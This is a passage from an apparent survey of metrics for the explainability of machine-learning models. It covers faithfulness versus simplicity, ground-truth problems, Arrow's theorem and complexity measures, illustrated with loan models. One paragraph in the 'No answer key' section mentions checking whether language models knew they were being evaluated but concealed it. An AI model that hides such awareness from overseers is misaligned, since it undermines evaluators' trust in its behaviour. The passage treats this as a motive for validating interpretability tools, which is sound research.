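Páez quotes Rudin's remark that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and so make that model unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out or get something wrong. Researchers have proved that simplicity and accuracy conflict in this way under particular definitions of each.

An explanation can be simpler without being false if it covers fewer cases. Erasmus and colleagues describe a network that computes the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, the shorter description "it returns the input" is exactly right. For applicants who earn at least $30,000, Model A's decision depends only on whether their debt is below $10,000. A metric based only on faithfulness and length would give high scores to explanations that covered almost nothing, so it would also need to include scope.

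Conflict between two qualities doesn't prevent anyone from measuring both. Suppose an analyst has four explanations of Model C that cover the same applicants:

| Explanation | Agreement with Model C | Items to read |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of parameters | 100% | 57 |
| First decision tree | 94% | 8 |
| Second decision tree | 90% | 10 |
| Single rule | 80% | 1 |

The first tree does better than the second on both measures, so the analyst can choose between them without weighting the measures. To rank the other explanations, she has to decide how much agreement she would give up for a shorter text. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this depends entirely on the task. They add that even a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless, for example if it tells someone that the result would have changed had they been a different age.

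The conflict between the two qualities makes a single ranking hard to justify, but does not rule one out if there is a way to decide how to weigh them against each other.

### No answer key

A researcher can check a prediction against the correct answer, but there is usually no correct explanation to check an explanation against. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four explanation methods to one prediction by a neural network that diagnoses diabetes. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients counted it as evidence in favour.

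Human judgement is a poor substitute for a known correct explanation. Gilpin and colleagues describe a case in which the explanation of a cancer diagnosis highlights the hospital's name on the scan. A doctor would mark that as the wrong part of the image, but the explanation may accurately show what a faulty model relied on.

For linear models, researchers often treat the coefficients as the true explanation and score other explanations by how well they agree with it. Rawal and colleagues show that common agreement scores reveal little because they compare only the order or sign of the features' importance. Suppose an explanation gives both of a model's two features positive importance and ranks the first higher. It gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters in one model and matters almost as much as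 the first in the other.

Researchers can also build test cases with known answers. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does this because an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without reflecting how the model reached them. However, success on artificial cases may not carry over to real ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that constructed labels for faithfulness depend on the tasks and interventions used to produce them. It also asks whether a language model has a single line of reasoning for an explanation to recover. If the computation is spread across many parts of the model, several partial explanations might be equally true.

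Interpretability tools most need checking in cases where there is no way to check them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic using such tools to look for signs that its models knew they were being evaluated but did not say so. The paper proposes practising on unusual behaviour whose cause researchers can find by changing the prompt and running the model again. If a tool failed on these easier cases, that would be a bad sign for the harder ones. Success would justify some extra trust, but it would not prove that the tool works where nobody can check it.

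Rawal and colleagues try to evaluate explanations without a known correct one to compare against. Their measure, AXE, takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and tests how well those features alone predict the model's output across a dataset. It uses real cases, so it avoids the unrealistic inputs that deletion tests create. But a feature can predict an output without causing it. If people with large debts also tend to pay late, an explanation that names late payments could score well even for a model that uses only debt.

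The lack of known correct explanations to check against mainly affects measures of faithfulness. A simulatability test needs only the model's outputs, which anyone who can run the model can obtain. One component of a unified metric is therefore uncertain, though better tests could reduce the uncertainty.

### The rate of exchange

Even if researchers could measure every component perfectly, they would still have to choose the weights that decide the ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Arrow* that averaging scores assumes the size of the differences between them is meaningful, which is not the case for criteria such as interpretability.

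One way to avoid weights is to rank the explanations by each metric and count each ranking as one vote.

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | X | Y | Z |
| Simplicity | Y | Z | X |
| Stability | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on faithfulness and stability, Y beats Z on faithfulness and simplicity, and Z beats X on simplicity and stability. Each one loses to another on two of the three criteria, so choosing by a majority of criteria gives no overall winner.

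Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles among accuracy and efficiency metrics in 51 of the 57 subjects in a benchmark that tests language models. Averaging each model's ranks prevents cycles, but in 44 subjects, adding one more model could then reverse the order of two models already on the list. Gordienko and colleagues did not test explainability metrics, so it is unknown how often these would conflict in the same way.

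The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can escape all such problems. With at least three options and at least two rankings of them, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings and always produces a consistent overall order.
- If every ranking puts X above Y, so does the overall order.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each ranking orders those two.
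- No single ranking always determines the result.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, showed that choosing between scientific theories has the same form as voting, with criteria such as accuracy and simplicity in place of voters. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that this choice has no unique algorithm, because several are defensible. If Arrow's theorem applies, the difficulty is worse, because no algorithm meets all of Arrow's conditions. Choosing between explanations by several metrics also has this form, with the metrics in place of voters.

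The theorem has exceptions, however. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real metrics do not produce every conceivable combination of rankings. Majority voting works, for example, if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it. This pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 settings tested, or about 41%.

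Another way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings contain, an idea of the economist Amartya Sen that Okasha applies to scientific theories. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes judging every criterion with the same set of grades. If "good" faithfulness and "good" simplicity represent the same amount of merit, the grades can be combined. But someone still has to set the rate of exchange by deciding which level of simplicity is worth as much as a given level of faithfulness. Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a general method that uses rankings alone, but not a metric that combines scores, provided there is a basis for comparing them.

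Researchers could try to learn the weights from people's judgements. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested all 127 combinations of seven metrics, using several kinds of statistical model to predict how people rated explanations. The best non-linear method, a random forest, had an average R² of only 0.067 across the combinations and a maximum of 0.331. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. Better weights would probably not help much, because these metrics seem to contain little information about the ratings. The result covers only counterfactual explanations, and ratings do not test understanding, so other metrics or outcomes might give better results.

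Gipiškis and Kurasova let whoever reports the results decide which property takes priority for the intended use when metrics conflict. Their evaluation card includes that choice and the reason for it.

### Metrics for one task at a time

Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark because tasks, users and criteria for success vary by domain. They complain that researchers optimise precise metrics without checking whether better scores help anyone. They propose "task-grounded" metrics, automated measures validated as proxies for people's performance on a specific task. Researchers would then have to test whether stability and sparsity help with the task in question, rather than treat them as good in themselves.

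For example, a bank might want explanations that help its officers find applications that Model C wrongly declined. A researcher could give officers explanations from several methods, count the mistakes they found with each, and check whether methods with better deletion scores helped them find more. If so, the bank could use deletion scores to screen new methods for this task. If shorter explanations worked better regardless of their deletion scores, length would be the more useful proxy.

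This approach also provides evidence about how much faithfulness to give up for a shorter explanation. If officers find more mistakes with an explanation that is slightly less faithful but half as long, the loss is worth it for them, though it may not be for applicants. The approach is expensive because every new task needs its own study with people, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that automated metrics cannot fully replace such studies even after one has been done.

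There is still a good case for wanting something more general, as Li and colleagues do. Dembinsky and colleagues note that results from different studies are hard to compare without agreed metrics, and Rawal and colleagues point out that shared benchmarks have often driven progress elsewhere in AI. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that explainability might mature as deep learning did, with methods first and theory later. They reply that rising predictive performance was a clear signal of progress in deep learning, whereas explainability has no such signal. A unified metric would provide one, which is a strong reason to look for such a metric but not evidence that it exists. Task-by-task validation could provide that evidence, if the same automated metric kept predicting how well people performed as the tasks and audiences changed.

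## Can the complexity of a model stand for its explainability?

Model complexity is the first of two starting points that Li and colleagues suggested for a unified metric. Software can easily count a model's parts, but it is less clear which parts to count and whether a count means the same thing for a decision tree as for a neural network.

### Counting parts

Researchers usually measure a decision tree's complexity by its depth (the number of levels of questions) or its number of leaves (the end points where it gives an answer). They count the rules in a rule list, the non-zero weights in a linear model and the parameters in a network. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, express the common view that a tree with fewer levels is more explainable. Their example tree predicts whether a borrower will default on a mortgage by checking whether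 the borrower's credit score is above 748 and, if not, whether payments are overdue. They describe depth as a proxy based on "known truths" instead of experiments with people.

Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* that a decision tree's depth is the largest number of questions any one decision can take, while its number of leaves is the number of regions it divides its inputs into. A chain of ten questions, in which one answer always settles the case and the other leads to the next question, has depth 10 and 11 leaves, while a full tree of the same depth has 1,024 leaves. Depth matters more to an applicant who wants to follow her own case, and the number of leaves matters more to an auditor who has to check every case.

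Here are the usual counts for the three loan models, assuming that none of the weights is zero.

| Count | Model A (tree) | Model B (linear score) | Model C (network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | – | – |
| Leaves | 3 | – | – |
| Non-zero weights | – | 5 | 48 |
| Hidden units | – | – | 8 |
| Adjustable numbers | 2 | 6 | 57 |
| Inputs used | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the last two rows have a value for every model. Counting the adjustable numbers puts the models in the order most people would expect, but the numbers being counted are of different kinds. Model A's two are dollar thresholds that a loan officer could read out as bank policy, while a weight inside Model C means little without the other 56 numbers. Training also chose Model A's questions and their order, which the count of 2 leaves out.

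Hu and colleagues conclude that complexity measures for different kinds of model usually cannot be compared directly. They also consider the number of parameters a weak measure of complexity within deep learning, because networks tend to have far more than they need. If training set Model C's eight output weights to zero, the network would give every applicant the same answer but still have 57 parameters.

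All models can be compared by file size. An online catalogue of explainability metrics hosted by DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists size in bytes as a measure for any type of explanation, assuming that sparse explanations compress better. But the number of bytes depends on the file format. Model C's parameters take up 228 bytes at four bytes each and 456 at eight, and the larger file is no harder to understand.

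### One rule in several forms

Suppose a bank approves an application if an odd number of five conditions hold, such as an income of at least $30,000 or debt below $10,000. The rule fits in one sentence, but a decision tree that checks one condition at a time needs 32 leaves to express it. Changing any one condition switches the count between odd and even, which reverses the decision, so every path through the tree has to check all five. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers, and each needs its own leaf.

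The same rule has a different size in other kinds of model. A list of approval rules needs 16 rules with five conditions each. A linear score over the five conditions cannot express the rule. A network built like Model C can express it with five hidden units and 36 parameters if its nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The five hidden units receive the number of conditions that hold minus 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. Their output weights are 1, −2, 2, −2 and 2, so the result is 1 when an odd number of conditions hold and 0 when an even number do.

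With twenty conditions, the sentence stays about the same length apart from the list of conditions, while the network needs 441 parameters and the tree needs 1,048,576 leaves. Anyone who measures complexity by size therefore has to choose a language first, and that choice can change which of two models looks simpler. Even Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, depends to some extent on the programming language.

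The shortest description of a model isn't necessarily the most useful one. A loan officer who has read the one-sentence description can predict every decision. But if an applicant asks whether a higher income would help, the officer has to say that it depends on whether the applicant meets an odd or even number of the other conditions.

### What a model could compute and what it does compute

Hu and colleagues organise research on complexity in deep learning around the distinction between expressive capacity and effective complexity. They illustrate it with the family of functions

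f(x) = ax² + bx + c

The most complex function in this family is a quadratic, so its expressive capacity is quadratic. If training sets a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, the result is f(x) = x + 1, and its effective complexity is only linear. In general,

expressive capacity of a family = sup {effective complexity of h : h in the family}

where sup, the least upper bound, is in simple cases just the maximum.

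The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is one measure of expressive capacity. It is the largest number of cases that a family of models can classify in every possible way. For example, a model might separate approved applicants from refused ones with a straight line on a chart of income against debt. If three applicants' points do not all lie on one line, each of the eight possible patterns of approvals and refusals can be produced by drawing a suitable line. No arrangement of four applicants allows all sixteen patterns, so the VC dimension is 3. For linear scores over five features, such as Model B's, it is 6.

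That happens to equal Model B's number of parameters, but a model family's VC dimension and parameter count can differ greatly. The family "approve if sin(a × income) is positive" has one parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite. There are arbitrarily large sets of incomes for which some value of a produces any chosen pattern of approvals and rejections.

VC dimension is a poor measure of explainability because it describes a family of models rather than a particular trained model. Suppose one bank's trained version of Model B has five substantial weights, and another's has a weight on debt and four zeros. The second is just a debt limit, yet both come from a family with a VC dimension of 6. Hu and colleagues add that the VC dimension of deep networks is generally so high that it offers little practical guidance.

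Effective complexity is more relevant, since people need explanations of trained models. A common measure is the number of linear regions. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a different linear formula in each. If Model C uses ReLU, each of its eight hidden units is switched off on one side of a flat boundary and on at the other. In a space of five inputs, eight such boundaries can create at most

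1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 + 56 = 219

regions. The terms are the numbers of ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 boundaries out of eight.

Adding layers can quickly increase the maximum number of regions. For a network with two inputs and eight units per layer, the bounds in the survey by Hu and colleagues imply a maximum of 37 regions with one hidden layer, at least 592 with two and at least 9,472 with three. Each extra layer adds only 72 parameters. Trained networks may fall far short of these limits. Hu and colleagues cite Hanin and Rolnick's finding that, for randomly initialised networks with one input, the average number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of units. Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones and matched their accuracy, which suggests that the deep networks had learned fairly simple functions.

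Counting regions has some merit as a proxy for explainability, because a network with a single region is a linear formula that someone could write out in the same form as Model B. But a linear model with 10,000 inputs also has only one region, while Model A has three leaves, each with a separate answer, and anyone can read it. The count also doesn't reflect how much neighbouring formulas differ, or whether any real applicant falls into a given region.

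### Measures built to predict errors

Researchers developed most of these measures to understand how networks learn, and in particular how well they generalise, meaning how accurate they are on new cases. Expressive capacity matters here because a flexible family can fit accidents in its training data. For a model f that training selects from a family F,

error on new cases − error on training cases ≤ sup over g in F of the same difference for g

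A limit on what a whole family of models can fit therefore limits how misleading training results can be. Hu and colleagues review the use of complexity measures to understand generalisation, monitor training, and choose or design models. They do not list explainability as a use, although Li and colleagues cited their survey as a possible source for an explainability metric.

A complexity measure that is good for studying generalisation could even be bad for explainability. Hu and colleagues list several properties that Neyshabur and others wanted from a complexity measure. One is that a network's complexity should go down if adding hidden units makes it more accurate on new cases. This makes sense for studying why very large networks generalise well, but a metric with this property would rate a network of a million units as simpler than Model C if the larger network made fewer errors on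 new applicants.

Liang and others also asked for invariance: if two settings of the parameters produce the same function, they should get the same complexity score. This too makes sense for generalisation, since identical functions make identical mistakes. It is questionable for explainability, because most people would much rather read the sentence about an odd number of conditions than the 32-leaf tree, even though both compute the same function.

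To use one of these measures for explainability, researchers would need to show that people with a given background and task understand models less well as the number rises. This would have to hold across trees, linear models and networks, and among models of equal accuracy, so that it did not merely reflect the difficulty of the prediction problem. Hu and colleagues found very little work, even outside explainability research, that compares complexity across different kinds of model. Their example is a study by Khrulkov and others that compared three types of network by translating each into the same algebraic form.

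### Three measures of a model's behaviour

The most direct attempt to compare unlike models ignores their internal parts. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, propose three measures that need only a model's inputs and outputs. They begin by writing the model's function as

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + interactions

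Here f₀ is the average output. Each of the next p terms is a main effect, the part of the output that depends on one feature alone. The last term is whatever the main effects cannot account for.

The first measure is the number of features the model uses. Software takes a sample of applicants, replaces one feature's value with another applicant's, and checks whether any output changes. If so, the feature counts as used. Molnar and colleagues tested this procedure on models of house prices. For decision trees, its count was off by an average of 0.28 features with samples of 10, 0.02 with samples of 50, and 0 with samples of 500. Because any change is enough, a feature that slightly changes one applicant's score counts as much as debt or income.

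Main-effect complexity describes the shape of the main effects. To find the effect of income, the software divides incomes into narrow bands. For the applicants in each band, it moves income from the bottom of the band to the top, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the change in output. Adding up these averages from the lowest band to the highest gives a curve, which statisticians call an accumulated local effect. The software then approximates the curve with straight segments, adding segments until they account for at least 95% of the curve's variation, and counts the numbers needed to describe them. A straight line scores 1. The overall score averages the scores of all the features, giving more weight to those with larger effects.

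Interaction strength is the share of the model's variation that the main effects miss:

IAS = E[(f − f_main)²] / E[(f − f₀)²]

where f_main is the average output plus all the main effects, and E means the average over the data. A score of 0 means that each feature's effect is the same whatever the values of the others.

Model B uses five features, and its score has a main-effect complexity of 1 and an interaction strength of 0. These values apply only to the score. The yes-or-no decision does have interactions, because whether another $1,000 of debt turns an approval into a refusal depends on how close the other four features put the applicant to the threshold. An analyst can therefore get different interaction strengths for Model B depending on whether she measures the score or the decision.

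Model A uses two features. Each main effect is a single step, which also has a complexity of 1, because two flat segments take one number to describe once the average is known. But its interaction strength is above zero, since lower debt helps only an applicant who earns enough. Suppose a proportion p of applicants pass each test, and passing one is independent of passing the other. The interaction strength is then

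(1 − p) / (1 + p)

This is 1/3 if half of applicants pass each test, about 0.05 if 90% do, and about 0.82 if 10% do. The two questions are the same in each case.

### Why the score depends on the data

A simple function shows where this dependence comes from. Take

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent, with variance 1 and the same mean μ. Let u₁ = x₁ − μ and u₂ = x₂ − μ be the distances from the mean. Substituting gives

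f = (2μ + μ²) + (1 + μ)u₁ + (1 + μ)u₂ + u₁u₂

The first term is the average output, the next two are the main effects and the last is the interaction. Each main effect has variance (1 + μ)², and the interaction has variance 1, so

IAS = 1 / (2(1 + μ)² + 1)

The interaction strength is 1/3 if both means are 0 and 1/9 if both are 1. If both are −1, it is 1 because the main effects vanish.

This isn't necessarily a flaw, because where the means are 1, a list of separate effects does describe the model's outputs more accurately, and Molnar and colleagues wanted to know when such lists are reliable. But it means the score depends on the population as well as the model. If a bank opened a branch in a richer town, its model could score as simpler without any change to the formula.

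When features are correlated, the score also depends on how the analyst separates main effects from interactions. A main effect can absorb part of an interaction without changing their sum, so the analyst needs a rule for dividing them. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, analyse x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Under their rule, the main effect of x₁ is a straight line, x₁ − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation. If the features follow a normal distribution, accumulated local effects give a curve instead, x₁ + ρ(x₁² − 1). With a correlation of 0.3, the interaction strength is about 0.48 using the curves and 0.83 using the straight lines. Similarly, measures of how much features help a model predict mix up interactions with dependencies between features, as *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies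 in Feature Attribution* (2024) shows.

### Results on real data

Molnar and colleagues applied their measures to seven kinds of model on four datasets. These are some of the results for predicting the age of abalone, a type of shellfish. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Mean squared error | Main-effect complexity | Interaction strength | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 8 |
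| Support vector machine | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 8 |
| Random forest | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 8 |
| Decision tree of depth 2 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 1 |

The support vector machine and the random forest are equally accurate, so Molnar and colleagues suggest choosing the support vector machine, which has linear effects and weaker interactions. Counting parts would not have allowed this comparison, because a support vector machine is a weighted combination of training cases and a random forest is a large collection of trees.

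The last row is less convincing. A tree of depth 2 that uses one feature is about as readable as a model can be, but its main-effect complexity is the highest of the four. The tree has four flat steps, which take three numbers to describe. Since a model with one feature cannot have interactions, its interaction strength of 0.02 presumably comes from estimation error. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that short trees can get high scores because their measures ignore a model's structure. They also note that interaction strength doesn't distinguish an interaction between two features from one among five.

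Some problems seem to need interactions more than others. On data about the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, a random forest had about half the error of a linear model (167 against 337) and an interaction strength of 0.25. On bicycle rentals, even the random forest had an interaction strength of only 0.06.

Molnar and colleagues also ran a simulation to show how the score can be used. They trained three models on 500 artificial cases with four features. As interaction strength rose across the models, plots of a feature's average effect became less representative of individual cases. This is good evidence that analysts can use interaction strength to tell when not to trust an average, but only indirect evidence about explainability, because the simulation compared plots with model outputs and involved no readers.

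In a final demonstration, they searched for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines from 11 chemical measurements. They minimised prediction error and all three complexity measures together, and kept 27 models. None of these could improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Three of them show the range:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Main-effect complexity | Interaction strength | Features used |
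|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.41 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 11 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Decision tree | 0.59 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 |

With these settings, the support vector machine behaves like a linear formula, even though people usually class such models as black boxes. Measuring a model's behaviour can reveal this simplicity, which a parameter count would not show.

The search produced 27 candidates rather than a single best model because nobody had specified how to trade off the number of features against the amount of interaction. In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) prefer to give experts the whole set and let them choose, because people often cannot say what compromise they want before they see the alternatives. This is a practical way to select a model, but it does not use a unified metric.

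Later work has used the same approach with different details. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts the features a model uses, the pairs of features that interact, and the features whose effect is not monotone, meaning that increasing the feature sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. Model A has two features, one interacting pair and no non-monotone features. For Model B, the counts are five, zero and zero. For the odd-number rule, they are five, ten and five, the worst possible score for a model with five inputs.

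The last count comes close to answering a question an applicant would ask, whether paying off debt could ever hurt her. Counting interacting pairs also depends less on the data, since x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ contains one such pair whether the means are 0 or 1. But a negligible interaction counts as much as a strong one.

Analysts can now compute the older scores with standard software. According to scikit-explain's *Feature Interactions* documentation page, an interaction strength near 0 indicates a purely additive model, and a main-effect complexity of 1 indicates linearity. But an additive model is not necessarily easy to understand. Its interaction strength is zero by construction, even if it has 500 features with a jagged curve for each. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) applies Lipton's point that interpretability is not a single concept to these models, which many researchers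 call transparent.

### Rebuilding a network as a tree

Another way to compare networks is to convert them into a form people can read and measure that. *Which neural network makes more explainable decisions?* (Zhang, Sun and Wang, 2022) proposed two measurements meant to capture how often and how easily someone could explain a trained network's decisions, along with algorithms that compute them automatically. According to *Big data big decisions*, an article from Sun's university, SMU in Singapore, the approach turns a network's choices into a decision tree and measures the tree's height. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella might take two questions, while deciding on a loan would take more. Sun says the purpose is to help a business that needs a certain level of explainability choose among several networks.

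Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained on benchmark datasets and found that their decisions often had low explainability by these measurements. They connect this with how easy it is to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network go wrong in ways that are hard to explain. Training a network to resist such changes did not necessarily make its decisions easier to explain, but retraining it on samples that the measuring algorithms had generated did. A developer could therefore use the measurements to improve a network as well as to choose one. However, "easier to explain" here means a better result on the same measurements that produced the retraining samples, so showing that people benefit would take a separate test.

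Any score based on tree height depends on which questions the tree may ask and how closely it must match the network. Suppose a model approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt, and both amounts are independent and spread evenly over the same range. A tree that may ask "Is income greater than debt?" matches the model perfectly with one question. A tree that can only compare one amount with a fixed number has to approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase. It agrees with the model 75% of the time with one question per applicant and 87.5% with two. Each further question halves the disagreement, so a staircase of this kind needs six questions per applicant and 64 leaves to pass 99%.

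*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) avoids the approximation with RENTT, a method that turns a network into a tree that computes exactly the same function. Because the tree shows the true calculation, the study could check popular post-hoc explanation methods against it, and found that they failed to reproduce the known explanations.

An exact tree can be much harder to read than an approximate one. For Model C with ReLU, the tree could test whether each hidden unit is on or off and have one leaf for each linear region. Every test would involve a weighted sum of all five features, and every leaf would hold a linear formula with six numbers. With 219 regions, the leaves alone would contain 1,314 numbers, compared with 57 in the original network. The tree's height would still be at most eight, so height alone would not show how hard the tree is to read.

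### SHAP Length

Mariotti, Alonso-Moral and Gatt (2022), in *Measuring Model Understandability by means of Shapley Additive Explanations*, measure how understandable a model is by the length of its explanations. They use SHAP, a popular method that takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and divides that difference among the features. Each feature's share, called its SHAP value, is based on how much the expected output changes when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over the possible sets of features already known.

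SHAP Length is the smallest number of features that together account for a chosen percentage of the explanation, ignoring plus and minus signs. Suppose the SHAP values for one applicant have these sizes: debt 0.50, income 0.30, late payments 0.12, account age 0.06 and accounts in good standing 0.02. The total is 1, so the length is 4 at 98%, 3 at 90% and 2 at 80%. Averaging the length over many applicants gives a score for the model. A companion measure, SHAP Interaction Length, covers interactions between features.

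SHAP Length makes very different models comparable, and Mariotti and colleagues used it to study the trade-off between understandability and predictive performance in classification and regression. In the slides for a later talk, *Navigating the Landscape of Explainable AI*, Mariotti (2023) plots the average 98% length of tree models against their numbers of nodes and leaves and describes the relationship as proportional. This agreement suggests that SHAP Length could extend size counts beyond trees, but both measures are proxies, so if leaf counts are a poor guide to what people understand, a measure that tracks them will be too.

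SHAP Length cannot exceed the number of inputs, so Model C would score at most 5, as would a network with the same five inputs and 57 billion parameters. This limit is reasonable if the aim is to predict how long a list of reasons an applicant will receive, but less reasonable for a developer who needs to know how the reasons combine.

The length can also fail to count features that matter. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.3 between x₁ and x₂. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ contributes 0.4 and its share of the interaction contributes −0.4, so its SHAP value is 0. An explanation of length 1 would include only x₂, although changing x₁ would change the output. They also point out that commonly used SHAP values depend on the model's output for unrealistic inputs. Two models that give the same output for every realistic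 applicant could therefore have explanations of different lengths.

SHAP values can also help check a translation like the tree in the previous example. Mariotti's talk describes a measure called ShapGAP, the distance between the SHAP values of a black box and those of the simpler model that stands in for it. A large gap could show that a tree makes the same decisions as Model C but gives the features different weight.

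The table below gives several of these measures for Model A, Model B and the odd-number rule. Each condition in Model A and the odd-number rule is assumed to hold for half of applicants, independently of the others. The last two rows use Model B's score.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Odd-number rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves in an exact tree with one-feature questions | 3 | No finite tree | 32 |
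| Inputs used | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Interaction strength | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 98% SHAP Length | 2 | At most 5 | 5 |

Model B is the simplest of the three by interaction strength, and Model A is the simplest by the other measures. The odd-number rule has the maximum interaction strength because no condition has an average effect, and its SHAP Length is 5 because all five conditions always contribute equally. Yet a loan officer who knew which conditions an applicant met could apply the rule by counting them and checking whether the total was odd, but would need a calculator for Model B.

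## What do theorems about complexity show about explanation?

Every measure in the previous section depended on a choice, such as which parts to count or which tests a decision tree may use. Theoretical computer science has two definitions of complexity that seem to avoid such choices. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Computational complexity is the amount of computing a problem requires. Researchers have used both to prove theorems about explanation.

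### The shortest program

The odd-number rule for twenty conditions needs an enormous decision tree, but a few lines of code can apply it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is small however someone writes it down. Model C's parameters fit in 1,824 bits, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 1,824 bits plus the length of the code that runs the network. Like effective complexity, Kolmogorov complexity describes the function that one trained model computes.

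Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f, and writes K(g) for its Kolmogorov complexity. The central quantity is a curve:

ε(k) = the smallest error of any explanation g with K(g) ≤ k

The error can be the average disagreement with the model or the largest disagreement on any input. Suppose the best explanation of Model C in at most 200 bits disagrees with it on 15% of applications, and the best in at most 600 bits disagrees on 4%. Then ε(200) is 0.15 and ε(600) is 0.04. The curve never rises, because a higher limit still allows the shorter explanations. But the curves of two models can cross, so someone who wants to rank the models has to choose a length or an error first.

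Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem states that any explanation sufficiently simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. To prove this, suppose an explanation g is simpler than the model f but gives the same output for every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so f is no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption.

This follows almost directly from the definition and implies very little. It doesn't limit how often the explanation is wrong, so one mistake in a billion applications would satisfy it. It also doesn't mean that a large model needs a long explanation, since a network with a billion parameters might compute the odd-number rule.

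Rao also argues that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero, but this can fail if some inputs never occur. A bank's model might contain an elaborate rule for applicants over 200 years old. An explanation that left out that rule would be simpler than the model and never wrong in practice.

A further theorem shows that the worst-case error is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, this means only that the explanation is wrong for at least one input. For a continuous score, the limit is zero, because two different scores can be arbitrarily close. Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. That conclusion would require the error to grow with the model's complexity, but this limit does not.

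### How long must an explanation be?

Theorems that relate length to error are more informative. One of Rao's theorems is about random rules, in which a coin toss decides the answer for each combination of yes-or-no conditions. With 20 conditions, the full table has 1,048,576 answers. Any one explanation is extremely unlikely to match more than three quarters of them. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of up to k bits, so if k is small enough, almost certainly none of them matches that many.

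Rao's claim that this holds for explanations almost as long as the table is too strong. An explanation that stores 60% of the answers and gives the more common of the remaining answers everywhere else would be wrong at most 20% of the time. Rao's counting argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or roughly 189,000 bits here. However, nobody would train a lending model to give random answers.

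Smooth functions are closer to real models. Suppose a model's score depends on d features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and moving an applicant a certain distance changes the score by at most L times that distance. One way to approximate the score is to divide each feature's range into m equal parts and store the score at the centre of every resulting cell. No applicant is more than √d/(2m) from the centre of a cell, so the error is at most

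L√d / (2m)

With L = 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the explanation has to store this many values:

| Features | Parts per feature | Values to store |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 |
| 10 | 16 | About 1.1 trillion |

Rao cites this growth as a reason that models with many inputs are hard to explain. But the calculation only shows that a table of this size is always enough. A linear score over ten features is also smooth, yet eleven numbers describe it completely.

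Showing that some explanations must be long requires a lower limit on their length. Rao proposes one for every smooth function, but it fails for a function that gives everyone the same score, because a very short program reproduces that function exactly. Even where the limit holds, it grows only in proportion to the number of features.

Counting programs gives a better result. We can divide each feature into four parts and give the score in each resulting cell a bump of 0.125, either up or down. Two functions with opposite bumps in some cell differ by 0.25 at its centre, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both, and each function needs its own. With five features, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 cells and 2^1,024 functions. There are fewer programs than that shorter than 1,024 bits, so at least one function needs an explanation of 1,024 bits or more. With ten features, this minimum rises to 1,048,576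 bits.

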